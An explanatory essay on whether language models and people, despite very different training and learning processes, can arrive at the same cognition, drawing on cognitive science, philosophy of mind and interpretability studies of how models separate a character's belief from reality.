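# Can different learning processes produce the same cognition? Language models, people, and the tests that could tell

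## How language models and people learn

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts text well, then adjusting them further to favour answers that earn a reward. People learn with a brain shaped by evolution, a body, the company of other people and far less language. Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the blogger Max H in *LLM cognition is probably not human like*, hold that LLMs and people probably also differ in their cognition, meaning the internal processing that leads from input to output (the difference view). Others reply that different learners can arrive at the same internal solution (the convergence view). Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss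 LLMs as "just next-token predictors" need a better justification than they have given. Both views start from facts about learning, which are easier to state exactly for LLMs than for people.

### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The lists produced between input and output are the network's internal activity. They change with every input, whereas the weights change only during training. The largest V4 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one piece of text.

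Those pieces, called tokens, are whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. A common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The network, called a Transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through layers of attention, which mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

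Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The network gives "Sydney" a score of 2, "Canberra" 1 and "Melbourne" 0. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which yields 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The training text continues with "Canberra". The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, here −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. Psycholinguists call this quantity surprisal.

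Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces this error. For each weight $w$, the training software works out the derivative of the error $L$, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If we treat the three scores as if they were the weights, the derivative for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token. This gives 0.665 for "Sydney", −0.755 for "Canberra" and 0.090 for "Melbourne". With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 1.67, 1.38 and −0.05. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.245 to 0.39, and the error falls from 1.41 to 0.95. In a real network, the software computes derivatives back through all the layers for every weight, and repeats the step over trillions of tokens. The error depends only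 on the output probabilities and does not directly constrain the internal activity that produced them, so a claim about cognition needs an argument beyond the known objective.

### Training after prediction

Developers call this first stage pretraining, and everything they do to the model afterwards post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reduce the same prediction error on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model before ChatGPT, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Developers later added training on problems with checkable answers, in which the model writes out its working at length before it replies. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of the field, credits OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 with showing that such trained reasoning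 could improve performance in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning on a checkable problem works roughly by comparing each of a model's attempts with the average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. Right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these weights. DeepSeek used a method of this family to train its V4 models. It first pretrained them on more than 32 trillion tokens, then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make specialist models for separate domains, and finally trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

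Reinforcement learning may be only a modest departure from prediction, on the account in *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The essay treats reinforcement learning as a way to produce training data. Computing power is used to find good attempts, and the model then learns to predict them much as it learned to predict internet text. This works only if the model already gives the right solution some probability. Still, the correct token in pretraining is the one a writer put there, while the correct answer in reinforcement learning is one that passes a check, and the working that leads to it can be text that no person ever wrote.

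The claim that LLMs learn by predicting human text is true of a model that has only been pretrained, but it is an incomplete description of the leading models of 2026, which also go through a second stage of training. Anyone who argues from how LLMs learn needs to specify which stage they mean, because a premise can be true of pretraining but not of the later stage.

### Five parts of a learning process

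A learning process is everything that determines what a system learns. It has five parts: the starting state before any data arrive, the architecture, the data, the objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers) and the update rule (how experience changes the system). Nobody disputes that LLMs and people have different architectures and different data, but researchers have long argued about what human learners start with and what they are trying to get right. The brain's update rule is largely unknown.

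**Starting state.** Before pretraining, an LLM's weights are random and its output is gibberish. Evolution gives a newborn's brain a great deal of structure, but researchers disagree about how much knowledge that structure amounts to. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) describes one camp that thinks infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and another that thinks they have constraints on learning from which such knowledge quickly emerges. Language researchers divide in a similar way. Nativists hold that innate structures encode key facts about language, while emergentists hold that general-purpose learning can extract those facts from what children hear. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that AI can start "very dumb and become very smart", while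 humans are "intelligent from the start".

Researchers can build a learner with little built-in knowledge and test how much it learns from a child's own experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head, and it matched many everyday words to the things they name. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) used recordings from eight homes. Their network began with random weights, sorted the speech stream into 20-millisecond sound units, and then learned to predict the next unit, one day of a child's input at a time. It acquired thousands of words, and its vocabulary grew along a curve close to the one the child's caregivers reported.

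That is decent evidence that learning sounds and words takes little built-in linguistic knowledge, but it doesn't address grammar, where nativists make their main case. The researchers also helped the network by replacing the noisy home audio with clean synthetic speech made from transcripts, and by scheduling sound units before words. Three internal settings, including how much old speech the network replayed each night, accounted for differences between children, so part of the match may come from the settings rather than the input. A learner that starts with random weights is still not a blank slate if its design and training schedule already favour the right answer.

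**Architecture.** A Transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers in one direction, and during training it can process a whole document in parallel. Nerve cells communicate in brief pulses and are connected in loops at every scale, and a listener takes in a sentence as it arrives. Recurrent networks, which the Transformer displaced, were closer to people in this respect. Keller and Eisenmann explain that these networks carried a running summary from word to word and lost detail over long texts, whereas DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens at once. An LLM that writes out its working has a kind of loop, since every token it produces becomes input for the next, but the loop runs through written text.

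**Data.** Language models learn from vastly more language than people do, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Frank bases his upper estimate for children on about a million words of surrounding speech a month, and his lower estimate on about 100,000. For adults who read, he adds two or three books a week over ten to fifteen years. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives figures for a 13-year-old and for Llama 3, an earlier model from Meta.

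| Learner | Language received | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5, little speech around | 6 million words | Frank |
| Child of 5, much speech around | 60 million words | Frank |
| Child of 13 | about 100 million words | *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* |
| Adult of 20 who reads heavily | 400 million words | Frank |
| Llama 3 | about 15 trillion tokens | *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* |
| DeepSeek V4 | more than 32 trillion tokens | DeepSeek |

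V4's pretraining text is about 80,000 times what the heavy reader has read by age 20, and about five million times what the five-year-old who is spoken to least has heard. (A word is often more than one token, but this hardly matters at this scale.) Many companies do not publish their totals, but *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

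Direct recordings support the table's figures for people. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day and transcribed 2,000 to 6,000 hours of speech per infant. In the eight homes of the word-learning study, the transcripts contain 6 to 27 million words per child over a median of 960 days. That is very roughly 0.2 to 0.9 million words a month, which is within Frank's bounds. Researchers can also choose how much text to train a model on. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, which *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes, train models on at most 10 or 100 million words.

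Children take in more than words, which makes them harder to compare with language models. *The Intelligence Gap*, from gentic.news, reports an estimate by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through sight alone as there is in the text that trains the largest models. He puts both at about 10^14 bytes, which over the child's 16,000 waking hours is nearly two megabytes a second. Counting words therefore understates a child's experience, but the estimate does not show that the extra data accounts for how children learn language. Much of what the eye sees from one second to the next is repetition, and children born blind learn to talk. Many of the strongest LLMs now also take in images, audio or video.

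Children also act on their surroundings and get responses, often in speech that adults have simplified for them. Frank counts this among the possible reasons why they need so little language. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* questions one version of this idea, that children learn efficiently because they choose what to learn from, since children left to themselves will watch the same video hundreds of times. Developers usually shuffle a model's training text, while children experience events in sequence. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* adds that babies form concepts first and learn words for them later, whereas an LLM has to work from words towards concepts.

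**Objective.** Engineers write down an LLM's objective, but nobody has a corresponding formula for the brain. The nearest candidate comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. If these theories are right, people and pretrained models share at least the general form of their objective. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* replies that people and LLMs may both predict and yet differ greatly in what they predict and how. For example, a toddler predicts where a ball will roll, while an LLM in pretraining predicts the next token in text that someone else wrote.

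Brain recordings have not settled the matter. Two of the papers that a commenter lists under Max H's post interpret the fit between language models and brain activity differently. One treats it as evidence for predictive processing, and the other raises the possibility that it comes from "just feature discovery", that is, from features that prediction happens to uncover. Prediction may also be only one of several human objectives, since people learn from pain, hunger and approval too. Reward in post-training is the closest thing an LLM has to these. Frank thinks this "interaction training" is probably why products like ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation.

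**Update rule.** Gradient descent requires calculating, for every weight, how a small change would affect the final error. There is no obvious way for this information to reach a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Neuroscientists have proposed ways the brain might approximate it, but none is generally accepted. The timing of learning is better understood. A person's brain keeps changing throughout life, whereas developers normally fix an LLM's weights before releasing it. Sleep seems to replay and consolidate the day's experience, which Raviv and colleagues imitated with their nightly replay.

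In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland compared how people and LLMs update by giving both the same new material and fine-tuning the LLMs on it. The people generalised well from what they had learned, while the models mostly failed to and were swayed more by their prior expectations. The people who did best had actively formed compact representations of the material while learning. But fine-tuning is only one way an LLM takes in something new. It can also pick up a task from instructions and examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It may be fairer to compare a person who hears the rules of a new game with a model that reads them in a prompt. The model then updates through its internal activity, by whatever means training has produced.

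## What it means for two systems to have the same cognition

A person who hears the rules of a new game and an LLM that reads them in a prompt may make the same moves. Whether their cognition is the same depends on what has to match. Two systems can be alike in their answers, in how they encode the problem, in the steps they take, or in the physical parts that carry out those steps. Someone who holds the difference view and someone who holds the convergence view may both be right, if the first is talking about the steps and the second about the answers.

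### Three ways to multiply 17 by 24

Most schools teach column multiplication. To multiply 17 by 24, a pupil multiplies 17 by 4 to get 68, multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, and adds the two to get 408. An older method uses only halving, doubling and adding. The pupil starts with 17 and halves it repeatedly, ignoring remainders, to get the list 17, 8, 4, 2, 1. Next to it, the pupil starts with 24 and doubles it as many times, to get 24, 48, 96, 192, 384. The answer is the sum of the doubled numbers that stand beside an odd number, here 24 (beside 17) and 384 (beside 1), which is again 408. A third method is to look up the answer in a printed table.

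The methods differ in how much work a problem takes and in the slips they invite.

| Method | Work for 31 × 24 and for 32 × 24 | A typical wrong answer to 17 × 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Four single-digit products for each | 102, from forgetting to shift the second row (68 + 34) |
| Halving and doubling | Four doublings and four additions for 31; five doublings and no addition for 32 | 384, from leaving out the top row |
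| Printed table | One look for each | 425, from reading the entry for 17 × 25 |

The weakest grade of sameness is agreement on the inputs that someone has tested. All three methods meet this standard for two-digit numbers, since a table of 8,100 products covers every pair. Agreement on all possible inputs is much stronger. The column and halving methods agree on every pair of whole numbers, and a mathematician can prove this without testing each pair. A printed table covers only the pairs it lists, and one for ten-digit numbers would need about 80 billion billion entries.

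Two systems share representations if they encode the inputs and intermediate results in the same way. A pupil represents 17 as one ten and seven units, while a computer usually represents it in binary as 10001, meaning one sixteen and one unit. To share an algorithm, the systems must also apply the same steps to those representations in the same order. Two pupils who multiply 17 by 24 using decimal digits encode the numbers in the same way, but they use different algorithms if one works in columns and the other halves and doubles. The strictest grade of sameness also requires the same physical mechanism, which two pupils roughly share but a pupil and a robot do not.

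Two systems that match at one of these grades don't always match at the grades below it. A pupil who adds 17 and 24 and a pupil who multiplies them may encode both numbers in exactly the same way but give different answers. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of work that compares brains and artificial systems, lists whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour as one of the field's central questions.

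The neuroscientist David Marr drew related distinctions in his book *Vision* (1982). His computational level covers what a system computes and why, his algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, and his implementational level covers the physical parts. A cash register, one of his examples, adds prices at the computational level. Addition is the right operation because, for instance, the bill should not depend on the order in which the shopper unpacks items. At the algorithmic level, the register may add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it may work in binary. At the implementational level, it may use gears or transistors. Cognition, in the sense of internal processing, belongs mainly at the algorithmic level, which is where the difference and convergence views really conflict.

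### Strong equivalence and its tests

Cognitive psychologists had to compare algorithms long before LLMs existed, because they wanted computer models that solved problems the way people do. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, distinguished weak equivalence (the same input-output behaviour) from strong equivalence. Dawson, in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, requires strongly equivalent systems to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, use the same algorithm, and run it on the same functional architecture. A functional architecture is the set of operations that a system can perform without breaking them into further steps. An adult and a young child may both multiply in columns, but their basic operations differ if the adult recalls that 4 × 7 is 28 in one step and the child has to count it out.

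Timing gives one kind of evidence. Pylyshyn looked at how the number of steps changes with the input, because total time also depends on the machine's speed. To find a symbol in a stored list, a computer that can fetch symbols by name needs about the same number of steps however long the list is. If a Turing machine, an idealised computer that keeps everything on one long tape, imitates the same procedure, the number of steps grows with the square of the list's length. By the same reasoning, someone who takes clearly longer over 31 × 24 than over 32 × 24 is more likely to be halving than using columns. Pylyshyn considered a matching pattern of this kind necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

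Response times can help distinguish processes that give the same answers, as in a 1960s memory experiment by Saul Sternberg that Dawson describes. People memorised a short list and then judged whether a given item was on it. Their response times rose equally steeply with list length for "yes" and "no" answers, which suggested that they scanned the whole list every time. If they had checked the items one by one and stopped at a match, they would have got through only half the list on average before a "yes", so response times for "yes" would have risen half as steeply as those for "no".

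Errors are a second source of evidence. Pylyshyn cites research on children's subtraction that explained seemingly random, silly mistakes with a large set of detailed rules and subprocesses. A third source is the sequence of intermediate states. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. From one solver's remarks they drew a map of 238 states of knowledge, and a program with 14 rules reproduced about 80% of it.

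Pylyshyn also proposed testing whether a process belongs to the architecture by changing what people believe about the task and seeing whether the process changes. In one set of experiments, people pictured a map they had memorised and shifted their attention from one place on it to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, as if the mind had a built-in picture that takes time to cross. But the instructions had told them to press a button when they "arrived". When Liam Bannon asked people only for the compass bearing of the second place, distance no longer affected their times. The effect therefore came from how people understood the task, not from a fixed property of mental images.

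A standing objection is that all this evidence is still behaviour, and that for any model that fits the behaviour, another with different representations would fit equally well. The psychologist John Anderson argued this in 1978. Pylyshyn replied that the same is true of every science, since one could adjust the laws of physics to fit a flat Earth, and that a theory that needs a new adjustment for each observation explains nothing. He added that scientists can treat some behaviour, such as timing, as evidence about the process rather than as another output the model must produce. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* puts less weight on behaviour, concluding that scientists can choose between competing models only if the models' states correlate regularly with states of the brain.

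Researchers can record and alter every internal value in an LLM, but its processing time is less useful for comparing it with people. A Transformer has a fixed stack of layers, so it takes no longer to process a hard token than an easy one, whereas a person hesitates over a hard word. Asking the model how long a person would take doesn't solve this problem. Pylyshyn had already ruled out a program that prints a reaction time with its answer, because the printed time need not reflect how the program reached that answer.

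### How finely to describe the steps

Strong equivalence doesn't require two systems to be made of the same material. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the general idea that different physical states can realize the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced this idea in 1967 to argue against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to all be in the same physical state when they feel it.

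Multiple realizability removes one argument for the difference view, that silicon cannot think as neurons do because it is silicon. But it gives no reason to believe that any LLM actually thinks as people do. Philosophers distinguish realizability, which is about what is possible, from realization, which is about what actually occurs, and the two are easy to confuse. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* reports that many scientists take humanlike output from machinery so unlike the brain as a sign that the low-level details do not matter. Those details may not matter for the output, but similar output does not establish that the two kinds of system share an algorithm.

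Lawrence Shapiro has challenged the idea of multiple realization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because they pull corks in the same way. If two devices work in different ways, about the only thing true of both is that they remove corks, which Shapiro calls "numbingly dull". This dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who groups systems by their outputs alone, but a weaker objection to grouping them by algorithm. A pupil and a robot that both use column multiplication share much more than right answers, since both will need about as much work for 31 × 24 as for 32 × 24, and both will get the same wrong answer if they fail to shift a row.

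William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the objection to multiple realizability that matters most for LLMs. They noticed that its defenders describe mental states coarsely, so people and octopuses both count as being in pain, but describe brain states finely, so their brain states count as different. If both are described at the same level of detail, they argued, the mismatch disappears. Mark Couch applied similar reasoning to eyes. Human and octopus eyes both see, but they contain different pigments, focus differently and respond to different light, so their functions are similar but not identical.

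Whether the two ways of multiplying count as the same algorithm also depends on the level of detail. Column multiplication splits 24 into 20 and 4, multiplies 17 by each part and adds the results. Halving and doubling in effect splits 17 into 16 and 1, multiplies 24 by each part and adds the results. Described like this, they are one algorithm used with different number bases, but described step by step, they are two algorithms. Both descriptions are correct. Anyone who claims that an LLM and a person share an algorithm, or that they don't, therefore has to choose a level of detail before seeing the results. Otherwise they can always defend the claim by switching to a coarser description if they want the algorithms to match, or a finer one if they don't.

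A more radical worry is that the claim that two systems share an algorithm is empty. In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Egan reports an argument by Putnam and John Searle that every physical system implements every computation. For example, one could label the changing states of a brick wall so that they spell out the steps of 17 × 24. The usual answer, which David Chalmers worked out in detail, is that a real implementation must also work for other inputs. If the input had been 18 × 24, a calculator would have gone through different states and reached 432, but the labels on the wall would not have given the steps for the new problem. This is one reason experiments that change a model's input or internal activity are better evidence about its algorithm than a single recording.

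### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block uses something like the printed table to argue that no amount of good behaviour guarantees intelligence. He imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After the interrogator's reply it searches again, using everything typed so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes the intelligence on display to the programmers, and compares the case to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

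Nobody could build Block's machine. If the interrogator chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 50 turns, the machine would have to store replies for 10^150 different conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block's logical point still holds, because it needs only one conceivable case in which the outputs are right and the processing is wrong, but this does limit what we can conclude from the case about LLMs. Even the largest LLM can't store a table of everything it can say, so when it succeeds on a wide range of new inputs it must be using a more compact procedure. It may still have memorised particular answers, including the answer to 17 × 24. And a compact procedure need not be the one people use, as the halving and doubling example shows.

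Block thought it equally mistaken to deny that a system is intelligent just because it works differently from the human mind. He called this "crude human chauvinism" and imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. So evidence that LLM cognition differs from human cognition would not by itself show that LLMs lack intelligence.

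Researchers who train models to behave more like people now give Block's warning too. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that a model which matches human decisions has captured the process behind them. It is hard to design a test that avoids this assumption. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers. A model gets material from a researcher's earlier work and has to reason about a new topic as that researcher would. The change of topic makes it harder to score well by copying style or favourite methods. Llama 3.1 matched the researcher's way of framing problems about equally well with this material (3.02 out of 5) and without any (3.03). The benchmark is a harder test of behaviour than most,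 but even a perfect score would have shown only agreement in outputs, because the benchmark rates the text that models write.

### When the past counts by definition

Block thought that the definition of intelligent behaviour must be "partly etiological", meaning it must refer to how the behaviour came about. Some philosophers go further and hold that what a thought is about depends on events that happened long before it.

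In a 1987 thought experiment, Donald Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word. If Swampman multiplies 17 by 24, it goes through the same steps as Davidson would and is prone to the same mistakes, but on his view the marks it writes don't stand for numbers.

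Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories of content with much the same consequence. For Millikan, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts' pumping explains why there are still hearts. Inner states get their content in a similar way. A frog has an inner signal that makes it snap at small dark moving things. The signal means food because it helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. Dretske relied more on learning within a lifetime. For him, a state represents a condition if learning gave the state control over behaviour because the state indicated that condition. Swampman has no ancestors and has not learned anything, so on both accounts its states have no content, at least at first.

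If these theories are right, one form of the difference view needs no experiment. A child's states came to control behaviour through a history of eating, moving and dealing with other people, whereas an LLM's came to shape its output because they reduced errors in predicting text or earned reward. Their contents may therefore differ even if every step of their processing is the same. Recordings of internal activity could not reveal such a difference, so the only relevant evidence would be how each system came about. The theories do not imply that the contents must differ, however. Training might have favoured some state in an LLM because it tracked facts about Canberra, and on Dretske's account that state might then be about Canberra.

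Jerry Fodor took Swampman as a counterexample to such theories. Swampman's friends could predict what it would do by attributing beliefs to it, just as they did with Davidson, so it seems perverse to say it has none. Millikan answered that she was proposing what beliefs really are, as chemists did when they identified water with H2O, rather than analysing the everyday concept of belief. She argued that intuitions about a freak accident that never happens are poor evidence against that kind of theory. Other philosophers divide content into a narrow part, which depends only on what is inside the system, and a wide part, which depends on its surroundings and history. On that division, Swampman and Davidson have the same narrow content but different wide content.

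The last reply is the most useful for comparing LLMs with people, because it lets us compare their processing without first settling what meaning is. Davidson and Swampman have the same cognition in the sense of internal processing, whatever their words refer to. Finding that an LLM and a person have the same cognition in this sense would still leave open whether they mean the same thing by "Canberra".

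### Which grades experiments can test

Researchers can check whether an LLM and a person agree on a given set of inputs, but not on all possible inputs. The two ways of multiplying can be proved to agree on every input, but such a proof needs a full description of both procedures, and nobody has one for an LLM or a brain. Any claim that an LLM and a person agree on all inputs is therefore an extrapolation, which is safer when the tested inputs are varied and new to the model.

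Researchers can measure representations with similarity scores and brain recordings, but a good overall score can hide differences in detail. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of meaning to explain how closely the brain activity of speakers and listeners matched. Overall, ratings from LLMs explained the match about as well as ratings from people, but they did so through different dimensions of meaning.

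Evidence about algorithms is less direct. It comes from errors, intermediate states and interventions on the model, and it always concerns an algorithm described at some level of detail. Matching answers are a poor guide, since networks with identical outputs can differ inside. Physical mechanism needs no experiment, because everyone agrees that chips and brains differ, and experiments on internals cannot test history-based content. The difference and convergence views can therefore be tested against each other only at the grades of representations and algorithms, and the results at the two grades may differ. A study that Downes (2026) quotes describes the alignment between LLMs and people as "jagged", with similarities in behaviour, process and representation alongside clear divergences.

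## The argument that different training produces different cognition

People who hold the difference view rarely spell out how they get from facts about learning to a claim about cognition. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Many different internal mechanisms would meet the same objective about equally well.
2. Which of these mechanisms a learner finds depends on its learning process.
3. LLMs and people differ in nearly every part of that process.
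4. Therefore, LLMs and people probably use different mechanisms.

*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument briefly. It points to "obvious, large differences" between how developers train a model like Anthropic's Claude and how a human learns. Its author therefore doesn't expect the character that a heavily trained Claude plays to resemble a person with the same quirks.

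### How far the premises hold

At the level of weights, it is trivially true that many mechanisms can meet the same objective. Swapping two units in a layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Nobody would call these different ways of thinking, so the argument depends on mechanisms that differ in their steps, as column multiplication differs from halving and doubling. Multiplication has several such mechanisms, but nobody knows how many there are for predicting text. Defenders of the convergence view reply that few mechanisms can perform hard tasks.

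There is good evidence that the learning process affects the mechanism. A commenter on *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by Anthropic researchers, cites a well-known result that a network trained to sort examples into categories can learn to match its training examples to random labels, but what it learns is useless for new examples. With the correct labels, the same network learns something that also works on new examples. The architecture and the update rule are the same in both cases, so the data must make the difference.

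This establishes only that some changes to the learning process change the mechanism. The argument needs a stronger claim, that changes as large as those between a child and an LLM usually do. Two pupils can learn to multiply from different teachers, in different languages, and both end up using columns. Much depends on each learner's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Suppose ten mechanisms would all do the job, and two learners settle on mechanism $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, independently of each other. The chance that they end up with the same one is

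$P(\text{same}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i q_i$

Suppose two learners each arrive independently at one of ten possible mechanisms. If neither has a preference, the chance that they match is 10%. If both favour the same mechanism with probability 0.9, and spread the rest evenly over the other nine, the chance is 81%. If they favour two different mechanisms just as strongly, it is about 2%. So someone can accept that many mechanisms are possible, and that the learning process selects among them, and still expect a match because both learners favour, say, the simplest one.

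The least controversial premise is that LLMs and people learn differently. The philosopher Robert Long, in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, also points out that LLMs exist in separate episodes, which someone can pause, restart or copy. But that is a difference in how a model runs, not how it learned, and listing differences doesn't show how much each one matters. The calculation above assumed that the two learners were independent, but they are not, because LLMs learn from text that people wrote.

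The LessWrong author's argument relies mostly on reinforcement learning in post-training. *The persona selection model* gives a reason to expect less change at that stage. It suggests that training tends to reuse mechanisms the model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. In one study it cites, fewer than 1% of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. The paper accepts that much more post-training could weaken this tendency, but it reports no noticeable weakening in 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably.

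Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only probable, and it doesn't specify the level at which the mechanisms differ. An LLM might encode 17 much as a person does and then multiply it using different steps. The argument also seems to imply that people blind from birth have a different kind of cognition, since they learn from very different data than sighted people do, yet few would accept that conclusion. The natural reply is that blind and sighted people share a brain design and an evolutionary history. But then the argument rests mainly on starting state and architecture, and the differences in data matter much less than the list suggests.

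### Predicting a drunk without being drunk

Human text might push a model towards human cognition, because one way to predict people is to think as they do. A model that has to predict pupils' homework, including the wrong answers, would benefit from multiplying in columns and sometimes forgetting to shift a row. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this idea in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

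They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in one bar. She has to learn each of them individually, because she stands in for an LLM, which predicts each word from everything that came before it. Suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as gradient descent adjusts an LLM's weights. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would think less clearly and might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person would learn to avoid such adjustments. She may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she stays sober. Similarly, a model that became confused whenever it predicted someone writing about a psychedelic trip might wrongly expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese.

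The four-step argument only makes shared mechanisms unlikely, whereas this one gives a reason why training would work against a particular shared state. But it applies only to states that harm prediction, such as drunkenness. A grasp of grammar or a habit of carrying digits doesn't harm prediction, so a predictor could well share those with the people it predicts. The actress is also an odd stand-in for an alien mind, because she is a person too and, even sober, thinks in most respects like the drunks she is watching. Her case shows that a predictor need not take on every passing state of the people it predicts, but not that it is unlike people in general.

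Yudkowsky and Soares argue that different training produces different cognition by comparing how people and LLMs predict anger. A person can predict how an angry friend will behave by letting part of herself be angry and seeing what she would do. This works because she and her friend have the same basic brain structure. An LLM starts without that similarity and has to learn to predict people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good reasoning about an uncertain event rarely simulates it in detail, since the reasoner has to consider several possibilities. If Alice might shout or walk out, a predictor has to give some probability to each, even though Alice will do only one.

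However, an LLM lacks a template only at the start of training. By the end, it may have learned one general model of how people react, which it adapts to Alice or Carol. This would amount to human cognition, rather than only a good theory of it, if the LLM went through the same steps as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what training produces by default. They don't deny that a machine could have something like a human mental state, but they think that anyone who expects deliberate training for humanlike behaviour to change the cognition behind it needs a further argument.

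### Looking for the truth behind the role

If LLMs are like the actress, a model that predicts a mistaken speaker should represent the truth separately from the speaker's error. When it continues a sentence spoken by a drunk who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should still encode somewhere that the capital is Canberra. Researchers have looked for this separation inside several models.

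*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on two models with about seven billion weights each. The models read stories in which a character has a false belief, like the classic one about Maxi, who doesn't know that someone has moved his chocolate to another cupboard. Zhu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, and the probes could recover both what the character believed and what was actually true. This result shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

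Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that Zhu and colleagues could also steer the models by altering their encoding of a character's belief, which suggests that the models use it. Steele and colleagues also altered activity inside models, to separate the stored answer from the selection of whose view to report. They gave the models a text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red, then had them complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts. They found one component that holds a colour, which they call a slot, and another that selects whose colour to report, which they call a router. When they copied the slot's contents from a run with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. A slot located using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, at roughly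 nine-tenths of full strength.

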